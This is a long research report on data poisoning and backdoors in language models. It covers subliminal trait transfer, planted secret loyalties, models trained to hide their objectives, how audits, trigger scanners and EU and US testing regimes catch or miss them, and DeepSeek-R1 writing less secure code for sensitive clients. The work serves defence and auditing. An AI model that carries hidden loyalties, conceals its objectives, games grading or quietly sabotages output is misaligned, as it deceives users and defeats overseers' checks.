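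Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak at middling ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that brought out the trait most, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to typical practice. Even so, the full fine-tuning result undermines the claim that only LoRA users need to worry.

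Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained under Qwen's usual system prompt named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time under the same prompt, but only 12.9 per cent with no prompt. A tester who left out the prompt could therefore miss most of the effect. Feng and colleagues report that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mention the teacher's favourite in replies to everyday questions.

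### What a stranger could plant

Outsiders who post text on the web to influence a model can seldom generate that text with a model that shares its starting weights, because developers normally begin pretraining from random weights that outsiders don't have. In a test by Dubiński and colleagues, a Qwen student's score at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent after training on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at the task. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for its control. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer of preferences between different base models.

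Planted text is also likely to change before it enters a corpus. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. A developer who has a model rewrite web pages might therefore remove the signal, but the rewriting model could introduce a trait of its own. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal wrote paraphrases, and when the student was the same model, they strongly passed on the preference for two of the five animals tested.

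Ordinary poisoning is easier for most web attackers. Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker, can openly praise its helmets, and this works even if it doesn't know which model will be trained on the text. A variant called phantom transfer uses ordinary prose with open references to the favoured subject removed, and it can pass a preference between different models. However, Feng and colleagues report that human readers and AI judges can often spot the preference in such data. Methods that work across models therefore tend to leave signs that an inspector can find.

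Open models are more exposed because anyone can download the weights that others will fine-tune. Oskar Hollinsworth of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reviewed the study for *Nature*. He told Live Science that an attacker could give a model a hidden aim, have it write useful fine-tuning data and publish the data for others who use the same base model. If Tarrow did this with arithmetic exercises and a shop trained its chatbot on them, the chatbot might start to favour Tarrow's helmets even though the exercises never mention helmets.

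Large developers face this problem internally when one version of a model writes post-training data for another version with the same base. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse there. An insider might also try to pass on a secret loyalty this way. Dubiński and colleagues had that danger in mind, but they tested backdoors and cheating as substitutes because secret loyalties are hard to produce and measure reliably.

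### When clean data strengthens the effect

Mixing in clean data as a precaution can backfire. Clarke and colleagues found this in their experiment with old bird names and also with number sequences. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 sequences for requests from a user called Michael. A student trained on these alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. The new student answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names.

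Whether dilution strengthened the poison depended on the data the researchers added. The table includes two further experiments. One used examples of cheating on a task's grading as the poison, each with a prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. The other used images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, wrongly labelled as 7.

| Poison | Clean data in the mixture | Planted behaviour, poison alone | Planted behaviour, mixture |
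|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences for Michael | Number sequences for other users | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number sequences for Michael | General instructions and answers | 0% | 0% |
| Cheating on the grading | The model's own answers to similar tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Cheating on the grading | School maths problems | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Patched digits labelled 7 | The same digits, unpatched and correctly labelled | 9.8% | 60.5% |
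| Patched digits labelled 7 | More of the other digits, correctly labelled | 9.8% | 6.2% |

The percentages are for German answers, misaligned answers and digits misread as 7, all with the trigger present. Clean data helped the poison most when it closely resembled the poison but lacked the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, in which the share of the teacher's trait that reaches the student is

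L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data of the same kind. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

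The formula is a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit every result. Gemma learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data. When training batches averaged less than one poisoned example each, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine setups tested. This may explain an earlier result that Clarke and colleagues cite, in which drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly stopped a preference from being passed on. That data had no trigger to separate the two teachers' examples, so the clean ones counteracted the others. A developer who combines data from several models could supply a trigger by accident, for instance if one model's output always uses the same template or covers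 the same subject.

### A record of which model produced the data

An investigator reading the owl teacher's numbers would not have found the preference, but a record of where the numbers came from would have led them to the teacher, where the trait is usually easier to see. Dubiński and colleagues' teachers answered in French for 95.5 per cent of prompts with female names, about four times their students' rate. The record would also show whether teacher and student shared a starting point. Cloud and colleagues concluded that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data come from.

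Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the model's name, but that would not be enough. In the owl experiment, the name would have been GPT-4.1 for both the teacher that favoured owls and the one with no favourite. An investigator would also need the teacher's system prompt, any fine-tuning it had received and its starting weights. The EU's template for describing training data covers synthetic data, but a public summary is unlikely to include these details.

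The record should also include models that choose or grade data. Feng and colleagues had a model prompted to prefer owls select examples from an existing dataset. Student models trained on those examples acquired the preference, although the selecting model had written none of the text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can also pass through the scores a model gives to a student's answers. They established this transfer in 17 of 46 valid setups.

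Clarke and colleagues suggest removing tags from the training text if they identify the model that generated it, since a tag could act as a trigger. The developer can keep the same information in a separate file.

A good record would also make a white-box test possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for an unknown trait by fine-tuning the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The skills the student learns vary with the dataset, while the teacher's trait should shift the weights in much the same way each time. The method therefore favours directions in which the average shift is large relative to its variance. Suppose four datasets shift the weights by 8, 1, 5 and 2 along a skill direction, and by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along the trait direction. The average shift is 4 for the skill and 1 for the trait,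 but dividing by the variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 200 for the trait.

The tester then exaggerates the shift in that direction and sees what the model starts to talk about. Egan and colleagues report that this revealed animal preferences without prior knowledge of them, and that removing the direction suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of performance. The calculation always produces a direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result. The method would also miss a trait that only some of the datasets pass on.

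None of these experiments tested a provenance record in use. Text collected from the web often has no reliable indication of which model, if any, wrote it. Even with an accurate record, a tester would learn only which model to question. Without a method such as Egan and colleagues', the tester would still have to guess what to ask it.

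## What auditors found with and without the training data

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the format in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained their model to aim for high scores in training, even at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questions never revealed it under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could. These are programs that split a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject.

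A game like this needs people with time to play it, and they can't play again once they know the answer. Later studies have mostly used software or fixed lists of questions. With these, researchers can test many models and see how changing the auditor's access affects the results.

### A secret loyalty and five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. If a user with extreme views wanted to commit violence or sabotage that would help the politician, the models encouraged it. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations written to elicit it, in at most 5 of 200 that lacked the activation condition, and in at most 1 of 100 where the crime would have helped a different politician.

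They then tried five ways of getting each model to reveal its loyalties. They asked it directly. They wrote the opening words of a confession for it to continue, once as an ordinary answer and once as private notes. They removed the chat format and had it complete a plain sentence about its loyalty. They also had it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge.

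| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique | Detection rate over all five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | These can include secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 17% | 3 to 6% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 33% | 5 to 17% |

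The activation condition was probably no help to auditors who didn't know the politician's name, because it describes a user who wants to help that politician. An auditor can't play that user without knowing who the politician is.

No detections in 150 answers is still consistent with a true rate of about 2 per cent, so a more persistent auditor might have obtained a confession. It would have been hard to recognise as true, because models often invent secret loyalties when pressed. Software that judged the answers flagged 106 as revealing the loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger read them and rejected 35. They could do so because they knew which politician and which condition to look for. A real auditor would not have known this, and so could not have told which of the 106 confessions were true.

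### Automated audits and the original models

Fixed questions are a weak test of a model that reacts to a particular kind of user, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source auditing program from Anthropic. Petri has a language model hold long conversations with the suspect model, then scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour. The researchers ran 20 audits of each model at each level.

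At the first three levels, Petri's scores could not reliably separate the loyal models from the original Qwen models. The researchers read the transcripts and confirmed that the loyalty had not appeared. At level 5 it appeared in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of conversations with the small, middle and large models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar-looking answers in 70 per cent of its own, so an auditor without the original for comparison could easily have mistaken a clean model for a loyal one.

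In a further test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers replaced the politician's name with four others in turn. At level 5, the true name produced higher scores than the others on three of Petri's four measures. At level 4 there was no meaningful difference. Testing a list of likely beneficiaries may therefore fail, because the right name may produce nothing unless the tester also has the right condition. With 50 names, 20 possible conditions and 20 audits of each combination, the tester would need 20,000 conversations, plus those with a clean model. A large developer could run that many, but could not be sure that the right condition was among the 20.

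The loyalty was also rather fragile, which made it harder to find. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data with a smaller share of poison. Those models showed the loyalty in 56 to 65 per cent of the conversations written to bring it out, but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations at level 5. The researchers think an attacker with better data could make such a loyalty more dependable. A more dependable loyalty would do more harm, but Petri would presumably detect it more often.

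### Reading the training examples

Lamerton and Roger also drew 100 conversations at random from each of these three models' training datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation would be as training data. The request did not mention loyalties or politicians, so Claude Haiku 4.5 started with even less information than a level 1 auditor.

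| Share of examples poisoned | Poisoned examples expected in the sample | Examples rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

It found at least one poisoned example at every rate, whereas questioning the models at the same level of knowledge had found nothing. An auditor who reads a poisoned example also learns what to look for next, because it shows the politician, the kind of user and the answer together. This could take the auditor from level 1 to level 5.

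Precision fell as the poison became rarer, but the software did not necessarily get worse at recognising it. Let π be the share of examples that are poisoned, r the share of poisoned examples that the software flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Across the three samples, the software flagged 9 of about 22 poisoned examples and 6 of about 278 harmless ones, so r is roughly 41 per cent and f roughly 2.2 per cent. With those values, the formula gives precisions of 73, 56 and 38 per cent, close to the observed figures. Precision fell because harmless examples outnumbered poisoned ones by more in each successive sample.

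Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But if the false-positive rate, f, is about 2 per cent, 100 examples from a clean dataset would also produce about two flags. Somebody has to read whatever the software flags, which is easy with three conversations and much harder with millions.

### From 100 conversations to a whole corpus

Suppose a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the largest in Souly and colleagues' experiments, consists of documents averaging 1,000 tokens. That makes 260 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned, or about one in a million. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one poisoned document is

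1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ

To make this 95 per cent, n has to be about 3.1 million, or 1.2 per cent of the corpus. Reading that many documents at a minute each would take one person about 26 years of full-time work, and the reader might not recognise the poisoned one. At the lowest rate that Lamerton and Roger tested, the same formula gives a sample of only 95. Their samples of 100 were therefore about the right size for their datasets, but poison in this corpus would be about 32,000 times rarer.

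Software could read all 260 million documents instead. If it performed as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, it would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned documents and 5.6 million harmless ones. A person would need about 47 years of full-time work to read the flagged documents at a minute each. For half of the flags to be correct, the software could flag no more than about one in 2.5 million harmless documents.

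These error rates come from very small samples and would not carry over exactly. A conversation that encourages political violence is more conspicuous than a comment praising a helmet from Tarrow, the imaginary manufacturer, and the web contains plenty of disturbing pages that nobody planted. Still, the calculation shows that false alarms are a larger obstacle than reading the corpus. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, software could read this corpus for $260,000. The 100-trillion-token corpus that Banerjee and Aarne imagine would cost $100 million, so a developer would probably use a smaller, less accurate model for the first pass.

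Inspectors might do better by looking for groups of similar documents among those flagged, though Lamerton and Roger did not test this. Poisoned documents usually have something in common, such as a trigger or a claim about one company, while false alarms are likely to be more varied.

Post-training data is easier to inspect. Ninety poisoned examples were enough to plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples contained that many, the software, with the same error rates, would flag about 37 of them and about 2,200 harmless examples. One person could read all the flagged examples in a week. This inspection would miss poisoned data that looks harmless, such as the number lists that pass on a love of owls.

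### Searching the weights for an unknown trigger

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained, and never see the training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set up its TrojAI programme with them in mind. From 2020, teams of researchers built software to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and NIST tested it on models the teams had not seen. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme concentrated on finished models and largely excluded the search for poisoned data.

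Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had clean ones to compare them with, but the signs of a backdoor became too faint in large models. Other teams used trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew. They still consider large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

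A program can search for an image trigger by adjusting each pixel slightly and checking whether it is getting closer, but it cannot adjust a word slightly. It also usually doesn't know what output the trigger should produce. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that attempts to search for the trigger and the output together oscillate without settling on an answer. A method called BAIT therefore searches for the output alone. It assumes that a backdoored model will complete the planted output when given an ordinary prompt and the output's first token. Trying every possible first token is far quicker than trying every possible trigger, but it works only if the backdoor always produces much the same text.

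The TrojAI report does include encouraging figures for language models, but they come from tests in which the researchers knew the triggers. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a backdoor is active. They measured the probes by ROC-AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random prompt that activates the backdoor than to a random one that does not; guessing would score 0.5. Across backdoors in 40 models, the median was 0.993 and the mean 0.935. The probes did better on backdoors whose output had always followed the trigger immediately in training (0.998 on average) than on those whose output could come later (0.865). These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best-performing layer of the model for each backdoor.

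A probe may not need to be trained on the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which probes trained only on general contrasts scored above 0.99. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, which rarely happens when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use.

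### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a way to search for a trigger without trying every possible text. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. When Microsoft's researchers gave such models only the special markers that set out a chat, the models often produced fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner has three steps:

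1. It prompts the model in this way many times and collects the text.
2. It picks out strings that stand out in that text as possible triggers.
3. It puts each string into prompts and ranks the strings by how strongly the model reacts.

The ranking draws on two signs in particular. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token of the prompt influences the next token of the answer. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attract attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The other sign is a fall in the randomness of the output, measured by its entropy:

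H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible output. If a model could begin a poem in 1,000 equally likely ways, H is about 10 bits. If the trigger makes it certain to write one fixed sentence, H is zero.

Microsoft also found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole phrase. But one of Souly and colleagues' models usually didn't respond to a phrase that merely resembled its trigger. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists such triggers among those the scanner may miss.

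In the same paper, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. The models were small by current standards, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

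*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) questions whether poison appears so readily in a model's output. The researchers had a model with a Harry Potter backdoor write 512 short passages without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. At that rate, a tester would need about 1,500 passages for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That is practical, and far fewer than the 3.1 million documents in the corpus calculation, but the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single passage. The tester would also have to notice the relevant passage among the others. Even less of the poison might appear if it came from 250 documents scattered through the pretraining data, since Microsoft's published account mentions only backdoors that Microsoft itself planted in existing models.

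The scanner needs the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model that they can only query. It also finds only triggers, so it would miss a general preference for Tarrow's helmets. It might find the phrase on Tarrow's vouchers if the phrase always produced the same warning about rival helmets. Even a working trigger is not proof that someone planted it, because Reese and colleagues found that models often develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data.

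### Whether auditors need more than questions

Lamerton and Roger ran only black-box tests on their models, and suggest that white-box tests might succeed where those failed. They also cite a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. AuditBench gives some support to the opposing view. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour.

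The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and use one other tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best three tools were all black-box and raised the rate to between 52 and 58 per cent. None of the white-box tools did as well, and one that was meant to make the suspect model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, because the model started reporting faults it did not have.

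The three successful tools used techniques that Lamerton and Roger also tried, such as writing the start of an answer or letting the model write the user's side of the conversation. But in AuditBench, a second language model generated a wide range of prompts for each technique. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. Lamerton and Roger used only ten handwritten prompts per technique, which may partly explain why they found nothing at the first three levels. The loyalty they studied was also narrower than many of the AuditBench behaviours, some of which, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation.

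Some of these tools worked by getting the model to reveal its training data. One model had been trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When it wrote the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked there, like the users in its training examples. From this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models revealing their training data. AuditBench did not include a tool that gave the investigator the training data directly, which might have been more useful than any of the tools it tested.

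The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it, the closest match to planted web pages, were the easiest to investigate. With one of the black-box tools, the investigator identified the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of them. The hardest were models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The investigator succeeded on these 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor cannot tell in advance which kind of model an attacker has produced.

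White-box tools sometimes produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. In models that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder showed activity related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to make better use of such evidence. The comparison therefore shows what a weak investigator could do with these tools, and an expert might get more out of them.

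### Comparing a model with its clean original

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) makes a stronger case for black-box audits, provided the auditor can also query the model from which the suspect model was made. It studies poisoning that has no trigger phrase but affects one kind of task. For example, a model might mention Guatemala in most of the poems it writes. The auditor knows neither the task nor the planted content.

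Their method compares the two models on 141 kinds of task. At each point in a text, it measures how far their predictions for the next token differ. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

D is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no possible words in common. Suppose the suspect model gives "Tarrow" a probability of 0.8 as the next word in a sentence about helmets, and the original gives it a probability of 0. If we group all other words into a single outcome, D is 0.61.

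Harmless fine-tuning changes predictions too, so a large difference doesn't prove poisoning. The method therefore takes the three tasks with the largest average differences and has both models write answers. It reports poisoning if the suspect model uses the same word or phrase in at least 60 per cent of its answers to a task and the original model never uses it.

Sun and colleagues tested this method on 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It correctly identified the poisoned task in 56 of them and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed had little effect. It found 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content into at least 60 per cent of answers. Access to the weights did not help the researchers find the poisoned task more often.

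An attacker could stay below that 60 per cent threshold. If Tarrow's name appeared in a third of the answers about helmets, the method would probably miss it, although the effect on sales could be considerable. The method can also miss common words. It missed poems that almost always mentioned birds, because the original model also wrote about birds. The poisoned task also has to be on the auditor's list. When the researchers removed it from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

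Auditors can miss a poisoned task when the model has also learned many harmless tasks in ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the researchers raised the number of harmless tasks in the training data from 20 to 40 or 100, and the number of correct reports fell from 8 to at most 2. Examining ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating the answers took 3.3 times as much compute.

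The method suits a company that has commissioned a fine-tuned version of an open model, because the company can download the original and compare the two. It would not reveal poison from pretraining, because the original would already contain the planted behaviour and both models would praise Tarrow.

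## Official tests before release and whether they look for poisoning

Auditors can sometimes find planted behaviour, especially if they can read the training data, but someone has to ask them to look for it. European law requires developers to test their most capable models, but this requirement does not mention poisoning. In the United States, a government centre is assigned to look for backdoors, but only in foreign adversaries' systems.

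### What the European rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, which means attacking the model on purpose to find its weaknesses (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). A systemic risk is, roughly, one that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. Whether a developer has to look for a planted behaviour therefore depends on whether the behaviour would pose such a risk.

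The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail for developers who sign it. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or powerful people, so it could include a chatbot secretly loyal to a government. A chatbot that favoured Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker, would almost certainly do too little harm to count.

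The Code mentions tampering with training data in two places. The first lists a review of the data for signs of poisoning as one of eight suggested ways to gather background information about a risk, so a signatory could choose a literature review or expert interviews instead. The second is firmer and requires signatories to check their training data for signs of tampering, or achieve the same aim another way, to reduce the risk of sabotage.

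But this check is one of the Code's measures against insiders, whom it defines as people or AI systems with access to the organisation's sensitive resources. A stranger who plants comments on other people's websites has no such access. The Code also exempts a model from all its security measures if a more capable model is already free to download.

Another part of the Act, Article 15(5), explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the text). In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts a ready-made component that the system's maker uses in training. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, which excludes ordinary chatbots. If a firm built a hiring tool on a poisoned chatbot model, Article 15(5) would apply to the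 firm's tool, although the model's developer has the training data.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary, lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The government asks developers to cover poisoning when they review threats to their systems.

### What an outside evaluator could do under the Code

The Code does more to give evaluators access than to address poisoning. Signatories should normally have independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. Where appropriate, both groups should get access to the model's internal activity, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the relevant training data. An evaluator with all of this could inspect training documents and run white-box tests, which few outside researchers can do with a commercial model.

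Evaluators would have too little time to check a corpus by hand. The Code describes 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. At a minute per document and eight hours a day, one person could read 9,600 documents in that time. If 250 of a corpus's 260 million documents were poisoned, a random sample of that size would have about a 0.9 per cent chance of containing at least one. Software could scan far more, but the evaluators would need staff to check what it flagged and access to the whole corpus.

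Evaluators must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's behaviour as the people who might misuse it. This requirement is sensible for weapons advice, where an evaluator can try the same tricks as a criminal. It is hard to meet for a backdoor, because skill helps much less when the evaluator does not know the trigger.

A poisoned model might also avoid outside evaluation. A developer can skip this step for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios that the developer can foresee, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known difference that would make it riskier. A poisoned version of a safe model could meet all three conditions. In the experiments with 250 documents, poisoning barely changed benchmark scores, and an unnoticed backdoor would not count as a known difference.

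Testing can continue after release. Signatories should give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 working days except in unusual cases. This could help detect belief manipulation, because outsiders with different interests would ask different questions. But access through an ordinary API is enough to satisfy this part of the Code, so these evaluators might be limited to black-box tests.

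### American tests of Chinese models

The US government's main testing body, part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it tested the Chinese models, but has since been renamed. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include assessing adversaries' systems for possible "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". For American systems, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The task that mentions backdoors would not cover a secret loyalty planted in an American model by an employee.

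The centre has published tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. These resemble a test for belief manipulation because they check for a consistent slant on chosen topics, though they do not search for poisoning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first test, from September 2025. The test compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives.

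The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI describes the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. For N questions,

score = (1/N) × Σ (talking points the answer agrees with / talking points listed for that question)

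If an answer agreed with two of a question's eight listed talking points, that question would count as 25 per cent in the average. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The fourfold difference in NIST's summary is therefore between two fairly low rates.

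In December 2025, CAISI published a similar test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Later assessments covered other subjects. CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added tests of security and safeguards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber capabilities.

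| Model | Results published | Agreement with party talking points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 12% in Chinese, 5% in English |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | not reported |

The first two rows are not directly comparable because CAISI expanded the set of questions between them. None of the three assessments from 2026 describes a search for backdoors either. The security tests of GLM-5.2 measured how well it resisted prompt injection, but a model could resist every such attack and still contain a backdoor.

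CAISI could have run white-box tests on GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It had less access to the American models in that comparison, which it queried through their developers' APIs, though it did get versions with some safeguards switched off.

These tests also tend to come after release. CAISI published its first DeepSeek results eight months after R1 came out. The GLM-5.2 assessment took 22 days, and the one on Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's launch but before the planned release of its weights. Timing matters more for open models because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

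### DeepSeek's code for politically sensitive clients

The security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a backdoor. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, though these were unrelated to the programming task. Banerjee and Aarne had imagined a coding assistant that reacts similarly to its client.

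CrowdStrike itself ran the full R1 model, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could have affected the answers. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the client, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent every combination five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person also rated 85 of the answers, and by that standard the second model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

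With no description of the client, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable. Lawfare gives 16 per cent for a Western open model in the same test. When the client was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent, 43 per cent higher than its baseline. CrowdStrike rounds this increase up to "almost 50%".

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description produced 250 answers (50 × 5), so the comparison is between about 48 vulnerable answers and 68. If all the answers were independent, chance would produce a rise that large about 1.4 per cent of the time. Among 120 descriptions, one or two would be expected to show such a rise even if R1 ignored the client. CrowdStrike reports that several differences were statistically significant but does not mention correcting for the number of descriptions tested. The more convincing evidence is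 that references to Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code worse.

R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. This difference is much too large to be due to chance. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases it often planned the whole program and then refused in a single sentence. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the Falun Gong was sensitive and that helping might be against policy.

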